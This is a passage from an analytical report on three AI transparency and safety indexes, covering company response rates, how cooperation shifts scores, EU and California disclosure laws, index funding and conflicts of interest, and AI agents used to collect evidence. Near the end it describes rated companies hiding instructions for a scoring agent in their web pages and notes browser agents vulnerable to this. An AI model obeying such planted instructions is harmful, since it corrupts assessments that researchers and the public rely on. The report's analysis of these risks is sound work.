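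New agents also appear faster than a yearly catalogue can track them. Staufer and colleagues presented the 2025 edition at a peer-reviewed conference in late June 2026, almost six months after its cutoff. Their paper mentions that an agent called OpenClaw attracted attention early in 2026, but OpenClaw is not among the 30 products in the index or the 95 candidates for inclusion.

### Running agents instead of reading about them

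Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard avoids many of these problems because its results come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Staufer and colleagues, who used it to check their list of candidates, say it has agent evaluations across nine benchmarks. Researchers can give a new agent the tasks that an older one attempted a year earlier, and can rerun the older agent if its developer still offers that version. This makes a benchmark series easier to repair than a set of cards.

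Benchmark series can break too, because a test stops distinguishing between agents once most of them complete nearly every task. A customer also can't learn from an agent's success rate at booking flights whether it asks before paying, or whether anyone outside the company has tested it for safety. The cards cover those questions but have little on performance, because developers had published benchmark results for only nine of the 30 agents.

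## What companies supply voluntarily and what the law makes them publish

Researchers can run a benchmark without the developer's help, but they rely on the developer to disclose what data went into a model or what happens to employees who report a danger. All three indexes therefore ask companies for information, and a company's refusal affects the results as well as the response rate. Laws in the European Union and California now require some disclosures. The group averages and shares in this section are original calculations from published figures unless credited to a source.

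### Who answered and who declined

| Index and edition | Request | Asked | Responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI, 2024 | A report on 100 indicators | 19 companies | 14 (74%) |
| FMTI, 2025 | A report on 100 indicators | 23 companies | 7 (30%) |
| AI Safety Index, Dec. 2024 | A survey of 85 questions | 6 companies | 2 (33%) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2025 | A survey of 34 questions | 7 companies | 3 (43%) |
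| AI Safety Index, Dec. 2025 | The same 34 questions | 8 companies | 5 (63%) |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | A survey of 35 questions | 9 companies | 5 (56%) |
| AI Agent Index, 2024 | Corrections to a card | Developers of 67 systems | 36% |
| AI Agent Index, 2025 | Corrections to a card | Developers of 30 systems | 23% |

These rates can be compared only within the same index, because checking a finished card takes far less work than writing 100 answers and getting permission to publish them.

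The FMTI's rate fell the most, partly because the team approached different companies. Wan and colleagues name 22 of the 23 companies they contacted in 2025. The team had also contacted 14 of those in 2024. Eleven of the 14 wrote reports in 2024 and seven did in 2025, so the rate among them fell from 79% to 50%, a smaller drop than the overall one. None of the eight companies new to the list wrote a report.

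Not all seven of the lost participants refused to take part. Microsoft declined, and Stability AI did not reply. The team scored Anthropic and Mistral even though they did not write reports. The other three (Adept, Aleph Alpha, and Hugging Face with its partner ServiceNow) are not among the 22 named companies. The team left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025, which may explain some of these absences.

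The 2025 paper lists three reasons companies gave for declining, without naming the companies. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this type of transparency did not suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third said its team was too busy. The results weaken the second reason, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers also have good reason to want the information, since they take on some of a model's risks when they build it into a product. The third reason is more plausible for a small company than for Apple, Microsoft or Nvidia, all of which declined.

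Companies may also have reasons they would rather not state. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data.

Companies that cooperate still decline to answer some questions, and some explain why. Google said it did not disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data, and that figures on computing could help competitors reconstruct its methods. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing 33 items, and Anthropic used the same sentence about proprietary information 27 times. IBM and Writer publish the computing figures that Google withholds. But Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing, so Google may have a stronger reason to keep its figures secret.

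An explicit refusal is still useful in a data series because it shows that the company saw the question and chose not to answer. A blank in a team-prepared report may mean only that the team missed a document.

### The safety survey

More companies answer the AI Safety Index survey now than for its first edition, but the list of respondents keeps changing.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 |
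|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Declined | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Cited public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Cited public sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Cited public sources | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | – | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | No | No |
| Mistral | – | – | – | No |

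In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute announced that five leading companies had participated in the survey "for the first time". Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had not answered before. According to the institute's records, xAI and Zhipu AI had answered in the first edition, and the Future of Life Institute (2025) had published OpenAI's response alongside theirs in July. The announcement is accurate only if it means that this was the first time as many as five companies had answered the same edition.

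Among the six companies in every edition, the number that responded to the survey rose from two to three and then to five, where it stayed. The overall response rate fell from 63% to 56% between the last two editions only because Mistral was added and did not respond. Among the six, Meta responded for the first time and xAI failed to respond for the first time, so the total did not change. The survey was also cut from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition, so some of the early improvement may have come from companies having fewer questions to answer.

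### Corrections to the agent cards

The AI Agent Index asks less of companies than the other indexes do, but still gets few replies. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the 2025 cards. Developers responded for 23% of the 30 agents, or about seven, and sent substantive comments for only four. Some companies, such as OpenAI and Google, make more than one of the 30 agents, so one company's failure to reply can count more than once.

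A rough calculation supports Staufer and colleagues' view that the response rate was higher in 2024 because that edition included academic groups, which the 2025 edition excluded. If the 36% refers to all 67 systems, developers responded for about 24. Academic groups had built 18 of the 67. If they replied for 13, companies replied for 11 of their 49 systems, or 22%, almost the same as in 2025. If academic groups replied for all 18, companies replied for only 6, or 12%, and have since become more responsive.

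### How a company's help affects its score

In the 2025 FMTI, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1 points and the others averaged 25.0. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company that writes its own report can include facts that it has never published or that outsiders would struggle to find. Companies that decline to write one may also be less open in general, and would score lower whoever wrote the report.

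To separate the two, the team compared scores on the six indicators that require a public release, where a company gains nothing by writing its own report. Readers can work out from the paper's other findings where the difference between the groups came from.

| Indicator | Company-prepared reports (7) | Team-prepared reports (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Change log | 7 | 6 |
| Terms of use | 7 | 6 |
| Open weights | 3 | 2 |
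| Code to train and run the model | 1 | 0 |
| Visible intermediate steps and guidance on responsible use (two indicators) | 14 of 14 | 7 of 12 |
| Average per company | 4.6 | 3.5 |

The last two indicators account for more than three quarters of the difference. One covers whether users can see the text a model generates before its final answer, and the other covers whether the company provides documentation that helps customers use the model responsibly. Every company publishes a change log and terms of use, so those indicators cannot be used to distinguish open companies from secretive ones.

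The estimated effect of who wrote the report depends on which indicators are counted. On all six, companies that wrote their own reports earned 76% of the points and those that declined earned 58%, a gap of 18 percentage points. On the full questionnaire the gap was 29 points. If 18 of those points reflect less openness among the companies that declined, the remaining 11 reflect who wrote the report. Without the two indicators that every company passed, the shares are 64% and 38%, and the gap of 27 points leaves only two for authorship. The test is good evidence that the companies that declined were less open, but it provides almost no information about how much their scores would have risen if they had written reports.

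Writing a report does not guarantee a good score. Anthropic, whose report the researchers compiled, scored 46, higher than four of the seven companies that wrote their own. But Anthropic did respond to its draft scores, as did DeepSeek, and the two averaged 39. The four companies that neither wrote a report nor responded averaged 18. This pattern fits both explanations, because a secretive company is also less likely to correspond with researchers.

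The unpublished information is probably concentrated in the upstream domain, which covers data, labor and computing. Only companies that wrote their own reports earned the point on 59% of the upstream indicators, compared with 17% of the indicators on the model and 22% of those on its use. IBM inflates the upstream figure because it earned all 34 upstream points, and an indicator counts even if only one such company earned its point. Still, some of these facts, such as an internal organization chart, are probably not on the web.

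The researchers could test this better by compiling their own report on a few cooperating companies before reading what those companies sent. The difference between the two scores would directly measure how much a score depends on who wrote the report. The closest existing evidence comes from the three models that the team scored under both methods. Their scores rose by between one and 50 points, so no single correction would suit every company, and the change of method did not account for all of the increase.

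### The points gained after the first draft

Companies could also raise their scores by responding to the draft. The published average gain in 2025 was 9.71 points, which must cover only seven of the 13 companies, most likely those that wrote reports. Scores are whole numbers, and seven is the only group size up to 13 that can produce this average, with a total gain of 68 points.

If so, their first drafts averaged 44.4. Without the points they gained afterwards, their lead over the other companies would have been about 19 points instead of 29, and the average of all 13 companies would have been at least 5.2 points lower than the published 40.69. Responses added only 1.25 points in 2023, so analysts comparing the two editions should compare first drafts as well as final scores. The team could make this possible by publishing both.

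The AI Safety Index has no comparable before-and-after scores, but its survey reveals facts that desk research would miss. Zhipu AI reported in 2024 that it used watermarks, which its website did not seem to document. In answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025, Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI all said they had released the same model version they had tested. OpenAI added that it had run its evaluations on an earlier version and then confirmed the automated results on the final one. Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave details of their whistleblowing policies in the December 2025 survey, and reviewers credited both for doing so.

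In July 2026, the five companies that responded averaged 1.83, and the four that didn't averaged 0.58. Responding can explain little of that difference, since Z.ai has responded every time and still has a D-, while DeepSeek's score rose sharply in 2025 although it didn't respond. xAI's score fell in the edition when it stopped responding, but reviewers had plenty of other reasons to mark it down.

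Refusing to answer the survey also has little direct effect on a company's overall score. Answering it is one of ten indicators in one of six domains. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, moving from the worst to the best possible grade on this indicator would raise the overall score by 0.07.

### Companies can change the series by withdrawing

An index that relies on cooperation gathers more information, but it also lets companies influence the trend by dropping out. The 2024 FMTI scored only companies that agreed to write reports. Under that rule, the 2025 average would have been 54.1 instead of 40.7, and the fall since 2024 would have been 3.8 points instead of 17.2. Leaving out the six companies that declined would have made the industry look more transparent, because five of them scored below 35.

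Scoring companies without their consent, as the team did in 2025, prevents them from avoiding a score by declining to take part. It also gives them a reason to take part, since a company that stays silent forgoes any points for unpublished facts. But the evidence changes whenever a company stops writing its own report, as Anthropic and Mistral did in 2025. Conversely, if a company declined one year and wrote a report the next, the change would show up as rising transparency.

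Cooperating companies also influence the questions. Wan and colleagues say they made some points, such as those for data sources and energy use, easier to earn "based in part on dialogue with companies". The changes are reasonable, and researchers need to know which questions companies can answer. But the companies that keep talking to the researchers help decide what counts as transparency, and those that would object most to a question can make the strongest case for dropping it.

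The team could keep the benefits by publishing two series. One would score every company only on what it had published before the researchers contacted it, and the other would add what companies supplied afterwards. Companies could not withdraw from the first series, and the difference between the two would show how much their cooperation contributed. Bommasani and colleagues came close to this in 2024 by marking which information was new. The obstacle is that researchers would have to search for the published information themselves, which company reports were meant to avoid.

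A series based on public evidence would still depend partly on the index. Facts that AI21 Labs disclosed for the 2024 edition became public, so a researcher searching for them the next year would have found them.

### What the law makes public

A company can ignore an email from a university with little consequence, but it risks a fine if it ignores a disclosure law. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models, the Act's term for roughly what others call foundation models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

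| Rule | What the public gets | What goes to regulators or customers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation; reports of serious incidents with the most capable models | Duties began August 2, 2025; the date for penalties, August 2, 2026, has passed |
| EU Code of Practice | Mostly voluntary disclosures, plus summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk | Safety frameworks and reports on individual models | A voluntary way to show compliance with the Act |
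| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks from the largest developers; a report with each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 1, 2026 |

The training summary is the most useful of these for the FMTI. Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must complete an official template covering public datasets, licensed data, web crawling, user data and synthetic data. This includes developers that release their model weights and those that have not signed the Code of Practice. Because all developers use the same template, the summaries could become a data series of their own.

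The EU AI Act's disclosure requirements cannot explain any of the 2025 scores, because the team assessed the companies' flagship models as of May 2025 and the Act gives developers of models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The requirements could raise scores substantially in later editions, but they would add at most about eight points to the overall average, since companies already earned an average of 3.7 of the 12 points for data acquisition in 2025. The actual increase would be smaller because some of the 12 indicators cover matters outside the purpose of the training-data summary the Act requires, such as data workers' pay and working conditions.

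Most of the other information the Act requires is not public. Regulators can ask for technical documentation, and companies that build on a model receive a version of it. The Code of Practice only encourages signatories to consider publishing such material and a summary of their copyright policy. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the FMTI, was one of the 13 independent experts who wrote the Code. His two roles help explain why the index and the template fit together well, but they also mean that the index partly measures compliance with rules he helped interpret.

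When the 2025 FMTI came out, seven of its 13 companies had signed the Code in full and xAI had signed part of it. These eight scored 11.2 points higher on average than the other five. Excluding IBM, the difference is about four points. The Code appeared midway through work on that edition, and Wan and colleagues conclude that it had not affected how much companies disclosed.

California's law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the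 public does not automatically see those reports. A separate California law covers training data.

The law's training-computation threshold excludes several companies that matter to the indexes. AI21 Labs said it trained its earlier model with about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. Outsiders often cannot check which models meet the threshold, because only IBM and Writer disclosed their training computation in the 2025 FMTI.

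For the companies it does cover, the law makes the existence of a safety framework more dependable as data. Twenty companies promised to publish such frameworks under the voluntary Seoul commitments of 2024, some of them joining later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists only 12 that had done so. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some effect, although several of these companies already had frameworks.

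Publishing a framework is weak evidence that it is strict. California requires large developers to follow what they publish and to explain material changes, but it lets them decide most of the content. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause development even as they added detail to their frameworks. Axios interpreted the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Counting published frameworks would miss these weaker promises, and the count will stop being informative once every covered company has one.

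Data from legally required disclosures can also have series breaks. Officials may revise the EU template, and California lets companies redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so a later report may contain less than an earlier one. State requirements are also politically vulnerable, since a presidential order in December 2025 directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. Rules also differ by country, and Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute says these requirements give Chinese companies stronger accountability than Western companies on some indicators.

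A developer would have to leave the EU market to avoid publishing the training-data summary that EU law requires, which is a much bigger step than declining to write a report for Stanford. The FMTI team could base a fixed set of training-data indicators on these summaries and keep requesting reports on subjects the law does not cover. It could also record, for each point scored, whether the company published the information unprompted, supplied it for the index or disclosed it because the law required it. Readers could then trace a rise in the next edition's average to its cause, at least for the companies that still respond.

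## Who does the work, who pays, and how much AI tools can take over

Recording why each fact became public would add work to an index that already takes eight academics a year to produce. The other two indexes depend on a campaigning non-profit and on researchers at eight institutions. The papers and accounts behind the latest editions do not give the cost of any of the three, so outsiders have to use author lists, acknowledgments and conflict-of-interest statements to judge how long each index can continue.

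| Index and latest edition | Who does the work | Disclosed funding | Who returned from the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI, Dec. 2025 | 8 academics | No funder named | 7 of 8 authors |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Staff of the Future of Life Institute and 7 outside reviewers | The institute's general funds | 6 of 7 reviewers |
| AI Agent Index, 2025 | 9 researchers | Stipends for two authors from MATS, a research fellowship | At least 4 of 9 authors |

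### The FMTI team's year

Wan and colleagues designed the new indicators from January to March 2025, and outsiders reviewed them until April. The team invited companies in late April, collected reports in May and June, scored them in July and August, and discussed the scores with companies until September. Settling the final scores, writing the paper and preparing the release took until December. To publish every December on this schedule, a team would have to start each edition a few weeks after finishing the last. A trend series needs stable questions anyway, and reusing the questionnaire would save most of the first four months of work.

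Companies contribute labor too. The 2025 paper thanks 39 people at ten companies, including seven at Google and five each at OpenAI and Writer. Companies that wrote reports had to gather answers from different teams and decide what they could release. The researchers don't pay for this work, but a company can stop doing it whenever its staff are busy.

The paper names no funder. It acknowledges an advisory board, outside reviewers and the person who made the charts, and lists Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models as the index's home. University salaries and student stipends probably pay for most of the work. If so, the index will last only as long as a few academics choose to work on it, and readers have no grant end date to look up.

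Seven of the eight people who wrote the 2023 edition also wrote the 2024 edition, and the same seven wrote the 2025 edition with one newcomer, Alexander Wan of UC Berkeley. This continuity helps the data series because written rules never settle every case. In 2025, for example, the team was lenient about how companies worked out which five data sources were their largest. A new team could read that in the paper but would have to guess how lenient to be.

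A small, experienced team can also lose much of its experience quickly. Academics who know in detail what a dozen AI companies disclose are attractive recruits for those companies. One of the seven, Kevin Klyman, worked on all three editions before starting a job at Google in October 2025, and took no further part in the project. The others could protect the series by asking each departing colleague to score a batch of old answers alongside a replacement.

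### Ties to the companies being scored

Wan and colleagues chose to define conflicts of interest broadly. Five of the eight authors disclose a tie to a company or to regulation.

| Author | Disclosed tie |
|---|---|
| Kevin Klyman | Joined Google in October 2025 |
| Percy Liang | Co-founded Together AI in 2022; consultant at Microsoft until May 2023; postdoctoral researcher at Google, 2011–12 |
| Shayne Longpre | Interned at Google in 2022 and 2024 |
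| Sayash Kapoor | Worked at Meta until December 2020 |
| Rishi Bommasani | Helped write the EU Code of Practice |

Klyman's move to Google is the most serious because of its timing. The team says it had settled all the scores before he started there, and that Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. But people usually discuss a job for some time before starting it, and the team was negotiating scores with companies in August and September. The paper gives only his starting date. A better safeguard is that the team publishes every answer with its score, so anyone can check whether it scored Google (41 points) by the same standards as Amazon (39).

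The index does not score Liang's company, Together AI. The company runs openly released models for its customers, so it would benefit if more developers released their weights. But the index awards only one point in 100 for open weights, which limits how much this interest could affect the results. Longpre's second internship was in the same year as the second edition, in which Google scored 47. The statement does not give the months, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped.

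Bommasani has no ties to the companies. His work on the Code is relevant to the choice of questions, not to any individual score.

The conflict-of-interest statement also discloses that the Stanford center and its parent institute have partnerships with many of the assessed companies, including Google and IBM. The paper says that these ties did not affect the methods or results. Readers will still ask whether they did, given IBM's record score of 95, and naming the index's funder would help to answer that question.

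Academic ties are harder to list. Nestor Maslej, an FMTI author with no company affiliations, was first author of Stanford's 2025 AI Index report. His co-authors on that report included Yoav Shoham, whom the FMTI paper thanks as a contact at AI21 Labs. This is an ordinary academic connection, and AI21 Labs scored nine points lower in 2025 than in 2024. The index teams also review each other's work. Stephen Casper of the AI Agent Index reviewed the FMTI's indicators, and Klyman commented on drafts of the second agent paper, which covers several Google products. The field is so small that banning every such connection would exclude most of the people qualified to help.

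### The gift behind the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has far more money than the academic teams. It had more than 35 full-time staff in December 2025. According to its *Financial Statements*, it spent $46.2 million that year, including $26.7 million on grants to other organizations, $5.8 million on marketing and communications, and $5.0 million on payroll.

The institute's audited accounts have no separate line for the index, but its payroll averages roughly $143,000 per employee. At that rate, even five people working only on the index would have cost about 1.6% of the institute's spending. The institute can easily afford the index, and the greater risk is that it decides to spend the money on something else.

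The institute also gets help from outside. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' safety frameworks, supplied the indicators for that domain and shared its evidence. The AI Whistleblower Initiative supported the research on whistleblowing policies, and two of the benchmarks in the current-harms domain come from the same Stanford center as the FMTI. For companies' safety research, the institute used AILabWatch, a tracker by Zach Stein-Perlman. The tracker was last updated in September 2025, so the institute had to add newer research itself for the July 2026 edition. A larger supplier could also stop updating its data, and the institute would then have to replace the data or drop the indicator.

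One donor provided 99% of the institute's revenue in 2025, and the accounts list grants of $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation. Other donors gave about $37,000 in total. The institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board.

The accounts do not say where Lightcone's money comes from, but it is probably from a 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values the donation at $665.8 million, but he gave it in cryptocurrency, so the institute may have received a different amount when it sold the coins. The institute's *Finances* page calls Buterin its largest donor "by far" and says that part of the gift serves as an endowment, which covered the gap between income and spending in 2025. The institute's own total assets were only $5.7 million at the end of that year,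 so another organization must hold most of the endowment, and Lightcone is the obvious candidate.

Earlier financial accounts fit this explanation. The table below shows the 2025 figures alongside those for 2023 and 2024 from the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*.

| Year | Contributions received | Grants to others | The institute's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.9 million | $9.2 million | $6.1 million |
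| 2024 | $21.1 million | $7.3 million | $8.6 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $26.7 million | $17.6 million |

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute spent far more than it received and sold investments. Its total assets fell from $11.8 million to $1.8 million that year, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. In 2024 its audited contributions were $21.1 million, but the institute reports that individual and new donors gave only $85,000. Most of the contributions were probably transfers from the endowment, so the audited total could mislead readers about how much the institute raised from the public.

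Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions, and the institute accepts no money from governments or AI companies, so it is less exposed to the companies it grades than a university center with corporate partners. But it has older ties to some people in the industry. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among those graded, provided seed money for the institute's first grant program shortly after 2014. The institute now lists xAI among the companies whose donations it refuses, and xAI's F in July 2026 does not suggest favoritism. Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, is one of the five directors and takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others.

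This arrangement helps a long data series because nobody has to persuade a new funder every year that a fifth or sixth edition is worth paying for. But the institute depends on regular transfers. Its cash at the end of 2025 would have covered about three weeks of spending at that year's rate, or less than two months if it had stopped making grants. A change of priorities at the institute or at Lightcone could end the index quickly, even if the endowment still had plenty of money.

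A change of priorities could also alter the index without ending it. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. If the index came to serve mainly as material for such campaigns, staff might prefer indicators on whatever legislators were debating that year, which would make the grades harder to compare from year to year.

### A catalogue led by a research fellow

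The AI Agent Index has the least secure funding of the three. Staufer and colleagues thank MATS for a research manager's help and for research stipends for two of the nine authors, Leon Staufer and Mick Yang, and they name no other funder. The remaining authors presumably did the work as part of their jobs or studies, or in their own time.

Staufer, who was on a temporary stipend, led the project and its data collection, developed the method, coordinated the annotators, made the figures and co-wrote the paper. A third edition will need either another stipend or a new coordinator. Casper and Noam Kolt supervised the second edition and could supervise another, but supervision takes much less time than managing 1,350 fields of data.

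The authorship has already changed considerably. Of the nine people named on the second paper, at least four worked on the first edition (Casper and three of the annotators), but seven of the first ten people named on the first paper are missing from the second. The new team changed the entry tests and most of the fields for good reasons, but turnover makes such changes more likely, because new people are less attached to the old method and may not know why their predecessors chose it.

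Academics also have a career incentive to revise an index rather than repeat it. They get more credit for a new framework than for filling in last year's form again, so a fellow with a few months to produce a paper has little reason to repeat the old one. This pressure affects the FMTI too. A funder that wanted a trend series could pay a research assistant to repeat a fixed set of questions every year, leaving the academics free to study new ones.

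The team has made a handover easier by publishing its annotator instructions and field definitions, archiving its sources, and opening a form for corrections. A successor could use these to reproduce a few old cards and compare the results before starting new ones.

### What the FMTI's search agent found

Much of the work in all three indexes is searching company websites and documents, which AI agents can now do. Wan and colleagues tested this in 2025 on the six companies that had not written their own reports. Team members searched for evidence by hand, as in 2023, and separately ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 model.

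For each of the 100 indicators in turn, the agent received the definition, the detailed criteria and an example of a good disclosure. It could run up to ten web searches, limited to the company's own sites and pages, and read any PDFs it found. It then returned the evidence with links, a list of what was missing, a score of 0 or 1, a confidence rating and a written justification. Annotators compared its evidence with the team's and marked whether the two were similar or one side had found more.

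| Company | Indicators where the agent missed information | Indicators where it found more |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 16 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 13 |
| DeepSeek | 9 | 11 |
| Midjourney | 4 | 8 |
| Mistral | 6 | 17 |
| xAI | 4 | 13 |
| Average | 8 | 13 |

The agent's performance varied by topic. Two thirds of its additional finds concerned the use and distribution of models, where the facts are scattered over policies, help pages and blog posts. On data, labor and computing, it found more than the team on only 0.5 indicators per company and missed information on 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because such facts are usually buried in a few long documents, such as technical reports, where one careful reading works better than many quick searches.

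The comparison cannot reveal facts that both searches missed, but a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough idea. If the two searches were independent, then:

missed by both = (found only by people × found only by the agent) / found by both

The published results don't include the number of indicators for which both searches found information. If it were 40 per company, the estimate would be 8 × 13 / 40 = 2.6 more indicators with information that neither search found. This treats "found more" as if the other search had found nothing, which was not always true. The searches were also probably not independent, since an obscure document is hard for anyone to find, and this dependence would make the true number higher.

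The team's errors were mostly a matter of overlooking relevant material. The agent also returned material that looked relevant but was not, which the team rarely did. Its answers were much longer than the team's, which left more to check, and often only someone who knew the subject well could tell whether a passage met the criteria. Wan and colleagues give no count of these false positives, so readers cannot work out how much time the agent saved once checking is included.

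Even a perfect search agent would not have made the 2025 edition much faster to produce. The team compiled its six reports in May and June, while seven companies were writing their own, and would have had to wait for those anyway. The agent could have saved weeks of human effort in those two months, but the team spent the rest of the year designing questions, scoring, corresponding with companies and writing.

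The agent may already have affected the trend. The team used all relevant information from both the human and agent searches, so it had fuller evidence on these six companies than a human search alone would have produced. Anthropic is the only one of the six that the team had also researched by hand in 2023. Its score rose from 36 in 2023 to 46 in 2025, when the agent found additional information on 13 indicators. Some of that information may have earned points, but the published comparison doesn't include the number of points gained, so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from better searching and how much from greater openness.

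### Checking the agent cards with GPT-5.2

Staufer and colleagues used AI tools at two other stages. To find candidates for the catalogue, they asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for significant AI agents, and people made the final selection. In one prompt, they asked for agents that were "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots".

After annotators had filled in the cards, the team checked them with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For each product and field, the model searched for primary sources and summarized what it found. In response to a second request, it turned the summary into a proposed entry with sources, a confidence rating and any disagreement with the existing entry. An annotator then compared the two entries, checked the sources and changed the card where necessary.

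This procedure was a safeguard and did not replace human work. It probably made the cards more accurate, since it could point annotators to pages they had overlooked. But Staufer and colleagues do not report an error rate for it, so readers cannot use it to estimate how well GPT-5.2 could fill in cards alone.

The check was also less independent than the FMTI's trial. The prompts gave GPT-5.2 the existing entry to verify, whereas the FMTI agent worked without the team's findings. A model that starts from someone else's answer may look for supporting evidence and stop when it finds some. A stricter test would give the model only the field's definition and reveal the human entry after it had answered.

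The Future of Life Institute's staff seem to have used AI at least occasionally. A link to an OECD study in the July 2026 report contains a tag that ChatGPT adds to the web addresses it supplies. The link is in a discussion of related work, so it doesn't show whether staff used AI to collect evidence on companies or whether reviewers used it to grade them.

### A new model is a new instrument

A team that relies on an AI agent for its index will want to use the best one available, but changing agents also changes how the index is measured from year to year. Suppose next year's agent finds five more facts per company that meet the criteria and were already online this year. If the team uses it for six of 13 companies, the average for those six rises by five points and the overall average by 5 × 6/13 = 2.3 points, so the industry would appear more transparent although no company had published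 anything new.

Model changes can also affect which products the index covers. A newer version of ChatGPT or Claude may suggest different candidates even if the prompt stays the same, partly because it searches better and partly because its training data covers different products.

Much as with new human scorers, in a new agent's first year the team would run the old and new agents on the same saved documents and publish the difference. It would need complete copies of company websites, because the live web changes between runs. It would also need to record the exact versions of the model, prompt and search tool, since a change in any of them can alter the results.

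The old agent may no longer be available. Anthropic can retire Claude 4 without consulting the researchers who use it, because the model runs on computers the company controls. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, since nobody can change or withdraw the copy they hold. Such a model may search less well than the best commercial one, but using the same model throughout matters more for a trend series than slightly better search.

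A frozen model could apply the same standard to documents from different years, which human teams struggle to do. For example, it could rescore the nine returning companies' archived 2024 reports under the FMTI's 2025 rules. If it scored both years' documents too generously by the same amount, the error would cancel out when an analyst subtracted one year's score from the other.

That last condition may not hold, because the 2025 reports are longer and many answers follow examples the team supplied. If a model gives higher scores to long or familiar-looking answers, its scores would show an improvement that human scores would not. Human scorers would have to check a random sample of the model's scores from each year.

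People would have to check a large sample of the model's scores. The FMTI's own two scorers disagreed on about 10% of scores in 2025. If the model and the human scorers disagreed equally often, with errors in both directions, checking 200 of the nine companies' 900 scores would leave a margin of error of about four points in the corrected average. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 465 checks, so automated scoring could save about half of the human work. It could save much more if the index needed to detect only large changes.

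The FMTI team may be able to check from its own files whether models disagree with its scorers that rarely. In the 2025 trial, the agent scored every indicator for six companies, up to 600 scores in all. Wan and colleagues published a comparison of the evidence but kept the agent's scores out of the results. Comparing those scores with the final human ones would require no new searches.

### The rated companies supply the tools

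The FMTI's agent used an Anthropic model to gather evidence on Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 checked cards on OpenAI products such as Codex. Index teams can hardly avoid using models from the companies they assess, because the companies that make the best models are also the ones the public most wants assessed. Downloadable models have the same problem, since in 2025 the FMTI scored five developers that release their weights, including Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

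The results for Anthropic show no obvious favoritism. The agent found more than the team on 13 indicators, the same as the average, and missed information on nine, one more than average. But one company is too small a sample to rule out a modest bias. People checked all the evidence and assigned every published score, so a biased agent would have had limited influence in 2025. Bias would matter much more in an index that scored companies automatically.

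Researchers could test for such a bias by having two models score both of their makers from the same documents. Suppose Claude gives Anthropic 48 points and OpenAI 36, while GPT gives Anthropic 45 and OpenAI 37. Claude might simply be more generous, or Anthropic might really disclose more, so the test has to remove both effects:

own-maker advantage = (48 − 45) − (36 − 37) = 4 points

The invented figures would suggest a combined bias of four points but would not show which model was responsible. A real test would need many repetitions because models do not always give the same answer twice. Adding a third model from a company outside the index would help.

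A model's maker could influence an index less directly. It sets the price and terms of use, decides how the search tool ranks pages, and, depending on the contract, may process the researchers' draft findings before anyone else has seen them. It could influence the index without bad intentions. For example, a routine update that made a model more cautious about judging companies could change thousands of answers.

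Any rated company, whether or not it makes the AI model that reads its documents, can also tailor those documents to the model. Matching the format of the FMTI's examples, as IBM did, is legitimate. But a company could also fill its pages with phrases from the published criteria while disclosing little or, in the worst case, hide instructions to the agent in a web page. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses to this kind of attack in two of the five browser agents they catalogued. Getting caught would embarrass a company far more than a low score, but it would be hard to prove that subtle wording was aimed at a machine.

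Using models from several suppliers reduces any one supplier's power and lets human scorers concentrate on the answers where the models disagree. Scorers should also check some answers where the models agree, since models trained on similar material can make the same mistake. Time saved on searching would be well spent on these checks and on the correspondence with companies that search agents cannot replace.

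## Indexes in other fields that lasted, broke or stopped

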